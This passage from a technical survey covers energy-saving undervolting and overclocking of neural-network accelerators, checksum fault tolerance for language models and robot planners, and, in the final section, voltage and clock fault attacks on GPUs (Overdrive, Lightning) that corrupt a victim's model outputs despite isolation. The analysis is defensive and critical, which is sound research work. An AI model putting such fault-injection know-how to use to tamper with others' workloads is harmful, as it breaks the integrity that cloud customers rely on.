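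For 8-bit activations and a full 24-bit accumulator, the limit is 16,777,214/255, or about 65,793, which would allow an output more than 500 weights at the maximum 8-bit size of 127. For 14 bits, the limit is 16,382/255, or about 64, so an output with 64 weights of 1 or −1 could have no other nonzero weights. At 11 bits, the limit is about 8.

Reducing the activations to 4 bits makes the condition much easier to meet. The 14-bit limit rises from about 64 to 1,092, and the 11-bit limit from 8 to 136. Quantization therefore helps by keeping the correct totals small enough to fit in the reliable bits, although it does not make late signals rarer.

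Requiring the weights to add up to zero also loosens the limit. The group's earlier method, *A2Q* (2023), lacks this requirement, and its limit is only about 32 for unsigned 8-bit activations and 14 bits. To meet the new condition, Colbert and colleagues subtract the average from each output's weights, scale the weights down if their total size is too large, and round them towards zero. Rounding may leave a sum slightly different from zero, but it never makes a weight larger in magnitude, so the total still fits.

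Their image networks, trained with 4-bit weights and activations, show the cost in accuracy on ImageNet:

| Accumulator | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 weights equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, no constraint | 70.2% | 75.9% | 25.8% |
| 16 bits | 69.8% | 76.0% | 44.0% |
| 14 bits | 67.1% | 75.7% | 67.7% |
| 12 bits | 56.4% | 72.0% | 84.4% |

At 14 bits, which corresponds to 1.8 GHz on the 2 nm array, ResNet-50 loses almost no accuracy and ResNet-18 loses about three percentage points. Colbert and colleagues suggest that larger networks lose less accuracy partly because they gain depth without getting wider, which gives them more capacity under the same limits. Running every layer of either network with the 11 bits available at 2.0 GHz would probably reduce accuracy too much.

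### Fitting a network to the hardware

Maras and colleagues enforce the limit more loosely, through a penalty during training. If the weights for an output exceed the limit, the training loss increases by 0.001 times the excess. This encourages the weights to shrink but does not guarantee that they fit. The full procedure therefore also checks each layer and can give it a wider accumulator:

1. Keep the first and last layers at 8 bits and start the others at 4 bits. Restore precision in some layers if accuracy falls too far.
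2. Prune the network by setting some weights to zero.
3. Compare each layer with the limit for its chosen accumulator width. Freeze the layers that meet it and retrain the others with the penalty.
4. If a layer still does not fit, slow its clock so that more accumulator bits become safe.
5. Look for the layers with the largest remaining energy-delay product, and try to reduce their precision and accumulator width.

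The team ran 200 rounds of this search for each of four networks. These were ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and two transformers, the image classifier ViT-B/32 and the small language model OPT-125M. They allowed up to a 1% loss of accuracy for the image networks. For OPT-125M, they allowed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to rise by one point.

The original 8-bit networks typically needed accumulators about 19 bits wide. Lower precision and pruning reduced the width needed in many layers, which saved up to 32% of energy compared with the nominal array. Training with the penalty added about 7%. The transformers needed 6-bit or 8-bit weights in many layers, so much of their work had to run at 1.4 to 1.8 GHz.

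### Choosing a baseline for energy savings

On average, the final design used 39% less energy than the 8-bit networks at 0.7 V and 2 GHz. That comparison combines the benefit of a lower voltage with the benefit of masking and retraining. An ordinary 8-bit array at 0.5 V and 1 GHz also saves energy, without any timing errors. Maras and colleagues report both comparisons:

| Network | Energy saved compared with 0.7 V at 2 GHz | Energy saved compared with safe 0.5 V at 1 GHz |
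|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 41% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 20% |
| ViT-B/32 | 38% | 14% |
| OPT-125M | 37% | 12% |

The two columns imply that safe operation at 0.5 V already saves about 28%. The right-hand column better shows what the new method adds to ordinary voltage scaling. The added saving is 18% to 20% for the convolutional networks and 12% to 14% for the transformers.

Even these savings may have little to do with overclocking. In the trade-off table, energy per clock cycle falls from 90 picojoules at 1.0 GHz to 60 at 2.0 GHz, at the same voltage. A faster clock does not reduce switching energy, so most of the difference probably comes from masking and gating more bits, and a smaller part from leakage. A chip running the same retrained network at the safe 1 GHz could gate the same bits. The published comparison does not include that case, because its safe baseline is an 8-bit network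 with 24-bit sums.

The faster clock clearly shortens the run time. Safe operation at 0.5 V takes twice as long as the nominal array. The final design takes only about 26% longer than nominal, as implied by its 39% energy saving and an average energy-delay product 23% below nominal. Maras and colleagues report an energy-delay product 46% lower than that of safe 0.5 V operation.

The method would compare better against a baseline of equal speed. Rough interpolation between the two safe operating points suggests that an ordinary array at about 0.62 V would match the final design's speed and save about 11% of nominal energy. The final design would use about 30% less energy than that array. That 30% includes savings from quantization and pruning, some of which an ordinary array could also get.

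Different baselines also distort comparisons between designs. Maras and colleagues list GAVINA's gain as 20%, beside their own 41% and 43%. GAVINA's gain is measured from 0.55 V, a voltage already low enough to save much of the energy, while theirs are measured from 0.7 V. GAVINA's 20% is also an increase in efficiency, equivalent to a 17% reduction in energy. Relative to safe low-voltage operation, the two methods save similar amounts of energy on ResNet-18, 17% for GAVINA and 18% for the 2 nm design.

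### Whether slow paths are rare

In ThUnderVolt, Zhang and colleagues relied on the older premise that a circuit's slowest paths are "rarely exercised". Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators*, likewise write that only a small subset of paths typically exceeds the clock period. Maras and colleagues disagree about systolic arrays, calling the worst case "not a rare occurrence but the operational norm". They argue that an array repeats the same MAC unit many times, so it has none of the obscure paths that a general-purpose processor uses only for unusual instructions.

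Because the unit is repeated, every copy contains the same long path, but not every addition uses that path. If every addition did, reordering the additions could not have reduced the timing error rate 7.8-fold.

In the near-threshold array that Nadeem and colleagues simulated, most operations took about 65% of the clock period or less, while a smaller group clustered around 120%. Timing errors were far from rare, since 15% to 20% of operations missed the clock edge.

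Much of the disagreement comes from whether each group counts errors per unit or across the whole array. At 85% of nominal voltage, ThUnderVolt's large array had an error rate of 0.01% per MAC operation, which put an error in almost every clock cycle. In a smaller array of 1,024 units, the same rate would put an error in about 10% of cycles if the units failed independently.

Clock speed also matters. Maras and colleagues run their array at up to twice its safe frequency, where even moderately long paths can be late. A unit slowed by transistor variation stays slow, so it keeps corrupting the outputs assigned to it whenever the data produce a long carry. Masking removes the unsafe bits from every sum, so its effect does not depend on how often this happens, whereas TE-Drop loses another product with each late sum.

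## ReaLM, CREATE and large models at low voltage

Masking high-order bits and dropping late products both require changes inside every MAC unit. Algorithm-based fault tolerance instead checks a finished matrix product with a few extra sums, which ordinary software can compute. Huang and Abraham introduced the method in the 1980s for large matrix calculations. More recently, researchers have used it to run neural networks, including language models, at voltages that cause timing errors.

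### Checking a matrix product with sums

Suppose A holds the weights for two outputs, one per row, and B holds the activations for two inputs, one per column:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The columns of AB add up to 62 and 72. The columns of A add up to [4, 6], and multiplying this row by B gives the same totals without computing AB, since 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. This works for any matrices A and B that can be multiplied, because multiplying a matrix on the left by a row of ones, e, adds up its columns, and e(AB) = (eA)B.

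If a late signal changes the 22 to 86, the second column adds up to 136 instead of 72, so there is an error of 64 somewhere in that column. To find the row, we use the row sums of B, which are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these gives 41 and 93, the correct row sums of the product. The first row of the corrupted product adds up to 105 instead of 41, so the error is in the first row and second column, and subtracting 64 from that entry corrects it.

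Multiplying two N × N matrices takes N³ multiplications, and the column check adds N² more. This overhead is 0.4% for N = 256 and larger for smaller matrices. The check misses errors that cancel, such as +64 and −64 in the same column. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even without an error, so the check has to allow a small mismatch.

### Shavette and an unmodified graphics card

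In *Shavette* (2024), Rinkinen, Koskinen and colleagues used these checks to undervolt an ordinary graphics card, AMD's Radeon RX 5600 XT. They ran two image networks, the small digit classifier LeNet and the much larger VGG16. The GPU computed each layer and its checksums, while the CPU compared the sums and controlled the GPU's voltage. The checks took fewer than 100 lines of code. Checksums don't work for nonlinear steps such as ReLU, so the GPU computed those twice, with different code each time to make one fault less likely to corrupt both results.

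They kept the clock fixed and lowered the voltage until the first mismatch. In normal use, the system would then raise the voltage slightly and repeat the calculation. The results for VGG16 were:

| Clock | Voltage at first error | Power at default voltage | Power at first error | Reported energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,820 MHz | 850 mV | 141 W | 116 W | 18% |
| 1,780 MHz | 835 mV | 142 W | 110 W | 21% |
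| 1,680 MHz | 800 mV | 137 W | 107 W | 25% |

The checks made VGG16 about 3.5% slower and LeNet 7.8% slower. With that extra time included, the published power and run times imply savings of about 15% to 20% over an unchecked GPU at its default voltage.

VGG16 stayed accurate until errors became common, so the checks detected errors before accuracy fell. However, they may give little warning of a crash. With LeNet at 1,780 MHz, the first error appeared at 812 mV and the crash at 805 mV, although Rinkinen and colleagues describe the first error as coming well before the crash. Mendes and colleagues found that other AMD GPUs can crash under heavy cache use without first producing any wrong values, in which case a checksum would give no warning.

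Other groups have applied the same idea to different hardware. *GreenMM*, by Tripathy, Bhuyan, Chen and others, lowers a GPU's voltage below the safe minimum and corrects the resulting errors in matrix products. *Safe Overclocking for CNN Accelerators through Algorithm-Level Error Detection* reports up to 60% more throughput from an overclocked FPGA. *Algorithm Level Error Detection in Low Voltage Systolic Array* and its successor *SCISSORS* build the sums into the array.

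### Where language models are fragile

Repeating a calculation after every mismatch works only when mismatches are rare. A 256 × 256 matrix product with 32-bit results contains about 2.1 million bits. If one bit in a million is wrong, 88% of products contain an error and must be recomputed. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to find out which errors in a language model can safely be left uncorrected.

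Language models are transformers, networks that represent each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers and pass it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention stage and a feed-forward stage. The attention stage brings in information from other tokens. It multiplies each token's list by three weight matrices to produce a query (Q), a key (K) and a value (V), compares queries with keys, uses the results to take a weighted average of the values, and multiplies that average by a fourth matrix, O. The feed-forward stage expands each token's list, then shrinks it with a matrix called FC2 in some models and Down in others. The model adds the outputs of O and FC2 (or Down) to the list that the token carries from block to block, and normalizes that list (rescales its numbers to a standard size) before the next stage.

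The team tested OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, two open models with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They rounded the inputs of each matrix product to 8 bits, flipped bits in the 32-bit results and let the model continue running. They then measured how much worse the models did on tasks such as predicting text, summarising articles and solving school arithmetic problems.

Flips in low-order bits made almost no difference. The harm from high-order flips depended on the format of the output. The outputs of K are converted back to 8 bits, which limits the size of any error, so beyond a certain point flipping a higher bit does no more damage. The outputs of O stay in floating point, so their errors are not limited in this way.

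O, FC2 and Down were by far the most fragile components, and Xie and colleagues attribute this to the normalization that follows them. LLaMA's version divides each of a token's numbers by the root mean square of them all. Suppose a token has 4,096 numbers of size 1, which gives a root mean square of 1. If an error turns one of them into 6,400, the root mean square rises to about 100, and normalization shrinks the other 4,095 numbers to a hundredth of their proper size. An error in K does less harm because it changes only how strongly tokens attend to one another, and the attention weights stay between 0 and 1.

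Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found the same weak point but explain it differently. They flipped single bits in three other language models. In the last block, flips in the outputs of Down cut accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 82–85% to 72–77%, while the matrices that expand the list were the most robust. They argue that expansion spreads an error over more numbers, while reduction concentrates it. Their argument does not explain why O is fragile in the models that Xie and colleagues tested, where it leaves the length of the list unchanged, whereas normalization explains the fragility of both O and Down.

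The two studies disagree about whether errors do more harm in early or late blocks. Xie and colleagues found errors in early blocks somewhat more harmful, while Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when they flipped bits in the last three or four blocks. The results may differ because the errors were injected at different stages. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit while the model was producing its first output token, so later blocks could partly correct an early error. Xie and colleagues injected errors throughout the time the model processed the prompt, when an early error can spread to the stored keys and values of every later block.

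### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, and stores each token's keys and values in a cache. In the decode phase, it generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache at every step. Xie and colleagues found that errors during prefill did more harm than errors during decode, both in summarising articles and in arithmetic. They reason that a corrupted cache affects every later token, while an error during decode leaves most of the cache intact.

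Part of the gap may come from the amount of computation. At the same error rate per bit, a long prompt receives many more flips than a short answer. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by injecting one flip per run, and they also treated the production of the first output token as a separate phase. Their averages over three models were:

| Where the flip occurred | Yes-or-no questions | Writing code |
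|---|---|---|
| No flip | 83.7% | 42.4% |
| Reading the prompt | 82.8% | 40.2% |
| Producing the first token | 79.5% | 38.5% |
| Producing later tokens | 83.7% | 42.0% |

The first column is weak evidence about flips in later tokens, because the first token already contains the answer. The coding task is a fairer test, and flips in later tokens did the least harm there too, although some of them occurred after the useful part of the program was complete.

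### A check that ignores harmless errors

Xie and colleagues held the total error constant and varied the number and size of the individual errors. Robust components such as K tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors badly damaged the output. Fragile components such as O tolerated many small errors but not fewer, larger ones.

Their check uses this pattern to decide when a product needs repeating. It compares the two sets of column sums, as in the small example above, and adds up the mismatches to get a total deviation D. It then counts the columns whose mismatch exceeds a threshold θ, given by

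log₂ θ = b − (a − 1) · log₂ D

The constant a is greater than 1, so the threshold falls as the total deviation grows. If the count exceeds a set limit, the array recomputes the product at nominal voltage. Otherwise it keeps the result, including any errors. The team chose a, b and the limit for each component by injecting errors and measuring their effect.

For example, suppose a = 1.5, b = 20 and the limit is four columns. These three cases all have a total deviation of 65,536, which gives a threshold of 4,096:

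| Mismatches | Columns above the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 column off by 65,536 | 1 | Keep |
| 8 columns off by 8,192 each | 8 | Repeat |
| 64 columns off by 1,024 each | 0 | Keep |

For a fragile component the limit is zero, so the first case would also trigger a repeat.

Xie and colleagues designed the circuit for a 256 × 256 array in a 14 nm process with a nominal voltage of 0.9 V. It added about 1.4% to the area and 1.8% to the power. They simulated errors in one component at a time. When K in OPT-1.3B ran at 0.72 V, errors raised perplexity by 18.54 without the check and by 0.29 with it. When V in LLaMA-3-8B ran at 0.70 V, the check reduced the accuracy loss on a sentence-completion test from 7.64 to 0.47 percentage points.

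The best voltage and the energy saving, measured against earlier protection methods, varied widely among components:

| Component | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 28.7% at 0.70 V | 24.3% at 0.71 V |
| K | 23.1% at 0.72 V | 24.2% at 0.72 V |
| V | 35.8% at 0.65 V | 24.7% at 0.70 V |
| O | 3.4% at 0.82 V | 2.4% at 0.83 V |
| Expanding matrices (FC1, or Gate and Up) | 15.0% at 0.75 V | 10.2% at 0.78 V and 16.6% at 0.77 V |
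| Shrinking matrix (FC2 or Down) | 3.1% at 0.83 V | 3.1% at 0.83 V |

The headline saving of 35.8% is for V, a small part of the model. In LLaMA-3-8B, V holds only about 2% of the weights in a block, while Down holds 27%. Weighting each component's saving by its number of weights gives an average of about 11% for LLaMA-3-8B and 14% for OPT-1.3B. This estimate leaves out comparing queries with keys and averaging the values, the two attention steps that use no weights. The savings in those steps were between 17% and 34%, and the steps make up a larger share of the work as the text gets longer.

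The check also helps less when a model serves one user at a time. In the decode phase, the model then multiplies each weight matrix by a single list of activations, and accelerators usually do this in separate vector units that the check does not cover. Batches of requests from several users can still run on the protected array.

### A planner and a controller in CREATE

*CREATE*, a 2026 study from largely the same group, extends this work to systems that control robots. In many of these systems, a planner, usually a large language model, breaks a task into subtasks, and a much smaller controller chooses each movement. The main test system, JARVIS-1, plays the video game Minecraft using a planner with 7.9 billion parameters and a controller with 61 million. To make an iron sword, for example, the planner lists steps such as chopping wood and mining stone, and the controller carries out each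 one in up to several hundred actions. A task fails if it takes more than 12,000 actions.

The researchers designed a systolic array in a 22 nm process with a nominal voltage of 0.9 V and a 2-nanosecond clock period. They used timing analysis to find each output bit's error rate at each voltage, and flipped bits at those rates when measuring energy savings. To compare the planner with the controller, they used a simpler model in which every bit was equally likely to flip.

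The planner began to fail when about two bits in 100 million were wrong. The controller withstood error rates up to about one bit in 10,000, which is 5,000 times higher. One reason is that the planner runs only once for many actions, so a bad plan can waste hundreds of them, while the controller can correct a bad movement at the next step. Several different movements may also be acceptable. The planner also does about 50 times as much arithmetic per run, so it has more errors at the same error rate, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

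Normalization accounts for another part of the difference. Large language models normally have a few activations much larger than the rest, and these largely determine the average and spread used in normalization. In one example, a single error raised the planner's average from 5.36 to 9.93. The controller's activations are more even, and an error raised their spread only from 7.05 to 7.21. The planner was most vulnerable to errors in O and Down, as in ReaLM, while the controller's components differed little in vulnerability.

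### Three protections

CREATE's first protection is a comparator at the bottom of each column that replaces impossibly large results with zero. An 8-bit output can be at most 127 times its scaling factor, so any larger result must be wrong. Zeroing loses the whole result, whereas TE-Drop loses only one product, but the comparators need no Razor flip-flops and increase the array's power by 0.10%. With one bit in 100,000 wrong, they raised the planner's success rate at making a wooden item from 0% to 85%, and at making a stone one from 0% to 83%.

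Errors within the valid range get past the comparator and can still distort normalization. The second protection makes the planner less sensitive to them by multiplying its activations by a Hadamard matrix, which spreads a large value evenly over many positions. With a 4 × 4 matrix, the list (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). Both lists have the same root mean square, so the normalization in LLaMA-type models divides by the same number. The designers multiply O and Down by this matrix in advance and build its inverse into the next weights, so the model gives the same answers with no extra work at run time.

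This rotation provides the best evidence for the theory that large activations make normalization fragile, because spreading them out helped. With two bits in 100,000 wrong, rotation alone raised success rates on the two tasks by 43% and 40%. It also makes the largest valid result smaller, so the comparator can use a tighter limit. Together, rotation and the comparator kept the planner working even with one bit in 100 wrong.

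The third protection adjusts the controller's voltage according to how much an error would matter. An error hardly matters while the agent wanders in search of a tree, because many movements are equally good, but one wrong movement can spoil the sequence when it is chopping the tree. The protection distinguishes these situations by entropy, −Σ p · log p, where p is the probability the controller gives to each action. Entropy is high when many actions are about equally likely and low when one stands out. A small network, running at nominal voltage, predicts the entropy from the camera image and the current subtask. Every five steps, a regulator on the chip lowers the voltage if the predicted entropy is high and raises it if it is low. The regulator takes at most 540 nanoseconds, compared with 942 microseconds for one run of the controller. This method cut the average voltage by about 7% compared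 with a constant voltage, without lowering the success rate.

At 0.75 V, unprotected agents almost always failed. Setting impossible results to zero restored 71% of the normal success rate on average across eight tasks, and adding rotation raised this to 97%. Computing energy fell by 40.6% with all three protections at the lowest voltages that preserved success. Zeroing contributed 11.1 percentage points of that saving, rotation 18.8 and adaptive voltage 10.7. A constant supply of about 0.69 V would save the same amount under the V² rule.

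Memory access uses energy too, so the estimated saving for a whole chip is lower, between 29.5% and 37.3%. These estimates come from circuit simulation and include other robot planners and controllers. *CREATE* also predicts 15% to 30% longer battery life, assuming a robot's computer uses at least about as much energy as its motors. The paper claims unchanged success, but a small decline could go unnoticed because 100 trials of a task that succeeds 90% of the time leave a margin of about six percentage points either way.

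### Restoring values in image generators

Setting a wrong result to zero works less well when every output affects a visible part of an image. *DRIFT* (Wen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over tens or hundreds of steps. Activations change little between steps, so its design replaces a badly wrong result with the value from up to ten steps earlier. Row and column checksums locate the errors, but if two errors lie in different rows and columns, the mismatched rows and columns cross in four places, and the design replaces all four values.

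The first two steps run at 0.9 V and 2 GHz because they determine the overall layout of the picture. Later steps run either at 0.68 V with the same clock speed or at 0.88 V and 3.5 GHz. In simulation, undervolting saved 36% of the energy on average, and overclocking made generation 1.7 times as fast. Standard measures of image quality barely changed, although about three bits in 1,000 were wrong during the later steps.

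### Random flips as a stand-in for timing errors

ReaLM, CREATE and DRIFT all take an error rate from circuit simulation and then flip bits at random, because simulating every late signal in a large model would take far too long. CREATE tests part of this simplification and reports similar success rates whether all bits flip at the same rate or each bit position has its own rate. But both versions place errors independently of the data and the MAC unit, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of these two dependencies, which are the main ways real timing errors differ from random ones.

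Some of the strongest evidence that timing errors depend on the data comes from the same university as *ReaLM*. *READ*, by Zhang and colleagues, made timing errors several times rarer by reordering the additions, which would not affect random flips. Li and colleagues present *READ* and *ReaLM* as parts of one research programme, but the language model experiments do not use the data dependence that *READ* found.

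Real errors may also affect several results for one token at once, because delays are correlated across the columns of an array, as Nadeem and colleagues note. ReaLM's check adds up all the results for a token in one column sum, so it would count these errors as a single mismatch. ReaLM might then keep a badly damaged token in a robust component, where it treats one large error as harmless.

Maras and colleagues expect units slowed by transistor variation to fail persistently. In an array that holds its weights in place, each column of units computes the same element of the output for every token, so one slow unit would corrupt that element repeatedly. ReaLM's check would detect mismatches for many tokens and keep repeating the product at nominal voltage. The result would be correct, but the energy saving could disappear. CREATE might set the element to zero for every token. Rotation would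 probably reduce the harm, because it leaves no single element especially important, but none of the experiments tests this.

A checksum can also miss errors of similar size, because those with opposite signs can cancel. Wen and colleagues assume that large errors seldom cancel, because timing errors are nearly random. In the earlier 24-bit examples, a late top bit caused an error of −8,388,608 when the sum should have turned positive and +8,388,608 when it should have turned negative. If both errors occurred in the same column, the column sum would be correct. Row sums would still detect them if they were in different rows, but a design that uses only column sums, such as ReaLM, would miss them.

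Repeating a computation is unreliable for the same reason. Huang and colleagues suggest producing the first token twice and comparing the copies. This suits the faults they considered, such as a bit flipped by a stray particle, because they are unlikely to happen twice. But a timing error may recur if the same data pass through the same unit in the same order. *ITHICA* (2026), a study of manufacturing defects, describes faults that appear only when certain sequences of inputs arrive at a certain speed. Their effects vary with supply noise, clock frequency and temperature. Data-dependent faults also occur in production AI clusters at normal settings. Repeating the computation is safer at a higher voltage, as in ReaLM, or with different code, as in Shavette's nonlinear layers.

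Unlike ReaLM, CREATE and DRIFT, Shavette was tested with real timing errors, though only on one graphics card and with two image networks. Its energy savings also depend less on how errors are distributed, because it raises the voltage at the first mismatch instead of judging which errors a network can tolerate. The larger savings reported for language models, robot controllers and image generators depend on judging this correctly. Testing those savings would require an undervolted chip running a full model, or a simulation that produces the same late signals whenever the same data reach the same unit.

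## Overdrive and Lightning, attacks through a GPU's voltage and clock controls

The ReaLM and CREATE experiments inject errors at random. An attacker who can change a GPU's voltage and clock while a model runs can instead try to cause errors where they do the most harm. Software often controls both settings, so the attacker may not need physical access to the GPU.

### A host that cannot read its guests' memory

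Many companies run their models on GPUs rented from a cloud company. Each customer gets a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares physical hardware with others. A program called the hypervisor starts the virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. Customers may distrust the hypervisor because the cloud company controls it, or because another customer might take it over through a software flaw. Several designs therefore stop the hypervisor from reading or changing a virtual machine's memory, including its memory on the GPU.

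*Lightning* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a gap in this protection. The hypervisor cannot reach the victim's data, but it still runs the drivers, the programs that operate the hardware, because it has to schedule work and manage power. Those drivers also control DVFS. If the hypervisor sets a voltage too low for the clock, the GPU makes timing errors in whatever it is computing, including the victim's model. Encryption and access rules do not prevent this, because they only control who can reach the data. Limiting voltage and clock frequency separately may not help either, since both can be within their permitted ranges and still be unsafe together.

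*CLKscrew* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) used software control of the clock to cause faults inside TrustZone, a protected area of ARM processors. *VoltJockey*, which shares some authors with *Lightning*, caused similar faults through the voltage on ARM and Intel processors. *Plundervolt* used the voltage controls of Intel processors to recover encryption keys from enclaves, protected areas that even the operating system cannot read.

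### Overdrive on AMD GPUs

Majid Sabbagh, Yunsi Fei and David Kaeli brought this kind of attack to GPUs in 2020 and called it Overdrive. Their first target was AES, a standard encryption method, running on an AMD GPU. According to Wang and Oswald's *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a program on the host's CPU sends the GPU a combination of voltage and clock outside the GPU's specification, which causes random faults in the program the GPU is running.

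Encryption is a good target for random faults because an attacker can learn from almost any wrong result. One wrong intermediate value changes the encrypted message, and comparing the correct and faulty versions can reveal the key. However, the AES program in this experiment contained code added for the attack, so an ordinary AES program might be harder to break.

The group then turned to image classifiers in a two-page paper, *Overdrive Fault Attacks on GPUs* (Sabbagh, Fei and Kaeli, 2021), which describes an attack that makes a convolutional network mislabel images. According to Wang and Oswald, the group improved the timing of the faults and examined how they lead to silent data corruption (wrong results that raise no alarm). Timing matters more here than in encryption because a network's later layers usually keep a random error from changing the label.

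### Random and aimed faults in Lightning

*Lightning* measured how much timing matters. Qiu and colleagues attacked four image networks on three NVIDIA consumer GPUs, the GeForce GTX 1050, GTX 1650 and MX230. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) or faces from the Yale collection of 165 pictures of 15 people.

The team first caused faults at uncontrolled moments, on the GTX 1650 only. Accuracy fell by between 1.9 and 6.8 percentage points.

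They then aimed the faults. They worked out which of a network's intermediate values affect its answer most, and disturbed the GPU when it was computing them. In one version of the attack, they chose these targets separately for each image. In the other, they chose one set of targets in advance and used it for every image. Either way, they aimed at only a handful of the thousands of values that a network computes for each image. The accuracies on the GTX 1650 allow a direct comparison:

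| Network and data | No faults | Random faults | Targets chosen for each image | Targets fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 98.2% | 94.0% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| AlexNet, digits | 98.7% | 96.8% | 26.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-18, small pictures | 97.6% | 94.1% | 31.1% | 36.0% |
| MobileNet, faces | 98.8% | 92.0% | 26.1% | 35.8% |

Across all the networks, data sets and GPUs, accuracy averaged 30.8% with targets chosen for each image and 37.2% with targets fixed in advance. Random guessing would score 10% on the digits and small pictures, so the networks generally still did better than chance. The two averages differ by only 6.4 percentage points, so an attacker loses little by not knowing which image the victim is processing. Some of a network's values are evidently sensitive to errors for most inputs.

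Qiu and colleagues also tried to make LeNet-5 give a particular wrong digit. On the GTX 1650, with targets chosen for each image, 67.9% of attempts succeeded. Faults that replaced the correct digit with a random wrong one would have produced the chosen digit at most 11% of the time. Zero was the hardest digit to produce, at 56.7%, possibly because it looks least like the others. Qiu and colleagues report that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to mislead a network, succeed in about 98% of such attempts. They attribute the difference to precision. Someone altering an image can adjust every pixel and try again many times, while a voltage or clock disturbance is imprecise and has to work during a single run.

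The journal version, *Lightning* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), reports an average accuracy loss of 69.1% from aimed faults and the same 67.9% success rate for chosen labels.

### Average-case and worst-case tolerance

A network that tolerates random errors well can still fail when an attacker chooses where the errors occur. Suppose 1% of the values it computes are critical, meaning that an error in any one of them changes the answer. If five errors occur at random, the chance that at least one hits a critical value is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Accuracy would fall by about five percentage points, much as it did in the random trials. An attacker who could choose where to place the five errors would change the answer almost every time.

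Random trials therefore mostly measure how rare the critical values are. Adding many unimportant values to this imaginary network would make it look more robust because random errors would hit the critical values less often, but it would not stop an attacker who targets them.

Language models also have weak points of this kind, especially the O and Down components. In more robust components, ReaLM's check treats a single large mismatch as harmless. That assumption is reasonable for accidental errors, but nobody has shown that it holds when an attacker chooses which value to corrupt.

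The same caution applies to any error tolerance measured with accidental errors, including the high error rates that TE-Drop and the DNN Engine withstand. Undervolting to save energy may also make an attack easier, because it uses up the guardband that an attacker would otherwise have to overcome.

The comparison of aimed and random attacks in *Lightning* probably overstates the effect of aim alone. Qiu and colleagues optimised the disturbance only for the aimed attack, and they do not report how many errors the random trials caused, so some of those trials may have caused none. Even so, the success rate for chosen labels is hard to explain without aim, because more random errors would not favour the attacker's chosen digit.

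### From a laptop to a cloud

The experiment used two laptops and a desktop computer, with small data sets. The Yale collection is so small that misclassifying a single picture changes accuracy by at least 0.6 percentage points. Today's cloud customers often run language models with billions of parameters, and it is unclear whether their size would help or hinder an attacker. A large model spreads its work over more of the chip and often over several chips, so any one value is harder to target. But one large error just before normalization can shrink all of a token's other values, so an attacker might not need to be very precise.

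No open-source version of the isolation designs was available, so Qiu and colleagues built a substitute on Windows. They replaced the virtual machines with containers, which are separated groups of programs that share one operating system kernel, and added a layer that encrypted traffic between the containers and the host. A container separates customers less strictly than a virtual machine does, so this set-up is a weak test of isolation. However, the argument that faults can bypass isolation depends little on the set-up, because a voltage dip reaches the GPU's circuits through the power supply and encrypting memory traffic cannot stop it. The experiment does not show whether the host of a real cloud has the necessary control over voltage and clock.

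Timing the attack would also be harder in a cloud. The attacker has to know when the victim's model reaches a particular computation. Qiu and colleagues could predict this because they ran the same model beforehand on a GPU in a known state, but cloud requests arrive at irregular times, and servers often group them into batches of varying size. Even in the laboratory, the real faults did less damage than simulated ones because they did not always occur at the intended time and place. A badly chosen disturbance can also crash the GPU, which the victim would notice.

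The attack also requires more knowledge than its threat model allows. Qiu and colleagues assume the attacker cannot see the victim's weights or network structure, yet finding the sensitive values requires running the network and measuring the effect of errors. An attacker could do this with a downloaded copy if the victim uses a public model. For a private model, the attacker would need a stolen copy or a close substitute, and neither *Lightning* experiment tests how well targets found on a substitute would work. Choosing targets for each image also requires knowing the image, which isolation is meant to hide. The version with targets fixed in advance avoids this problem.

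### What data-centre GPUs let a host change

Lightning did the least damage on the MX230, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of voltages and clocks available for the attack on that GPU. The damage an attack could do on a data-centre GPU therefore depends heavily on which voltage and clock controls are available to the host.

NVIDIA's management software lets an administrator view and change some of these settings. A user posted the software's readout for an A100, a data-centre GPU, in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Power consumption of GPUs does not go above 100W*. The readout lists a power limit with a range of 100 to 400 watts, along with current and maximum clock frequencies. It gives the current voltage but no voltage range. This suggests that the standard tool offers no direct voltage control on the A100, although lower-level commands might.

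Letting the host set a GPU's power limit is safer than letting it choose any voltage and clock. When a GPU reaches its power limit, it normally slows down by switching to another voltage and frequency pair set by the manufacturer. The work takes longer, but the results should stay correct.

Newer data-centre GPUs also have a confidential-computing mode, which NVIDIA introduced with the H100. The customer's virtual machine encrypts everything it sends, and the GPU decrypts it only inside a protected region of its memory. Before sending any data, the customer can request a signed report confirming that the GPU is genuine and runs the expected firmware, a step called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says this lets the operator run a workload "without being able to read or alter it". A successful fault attack would let the operator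 alter the workload despite these protections.

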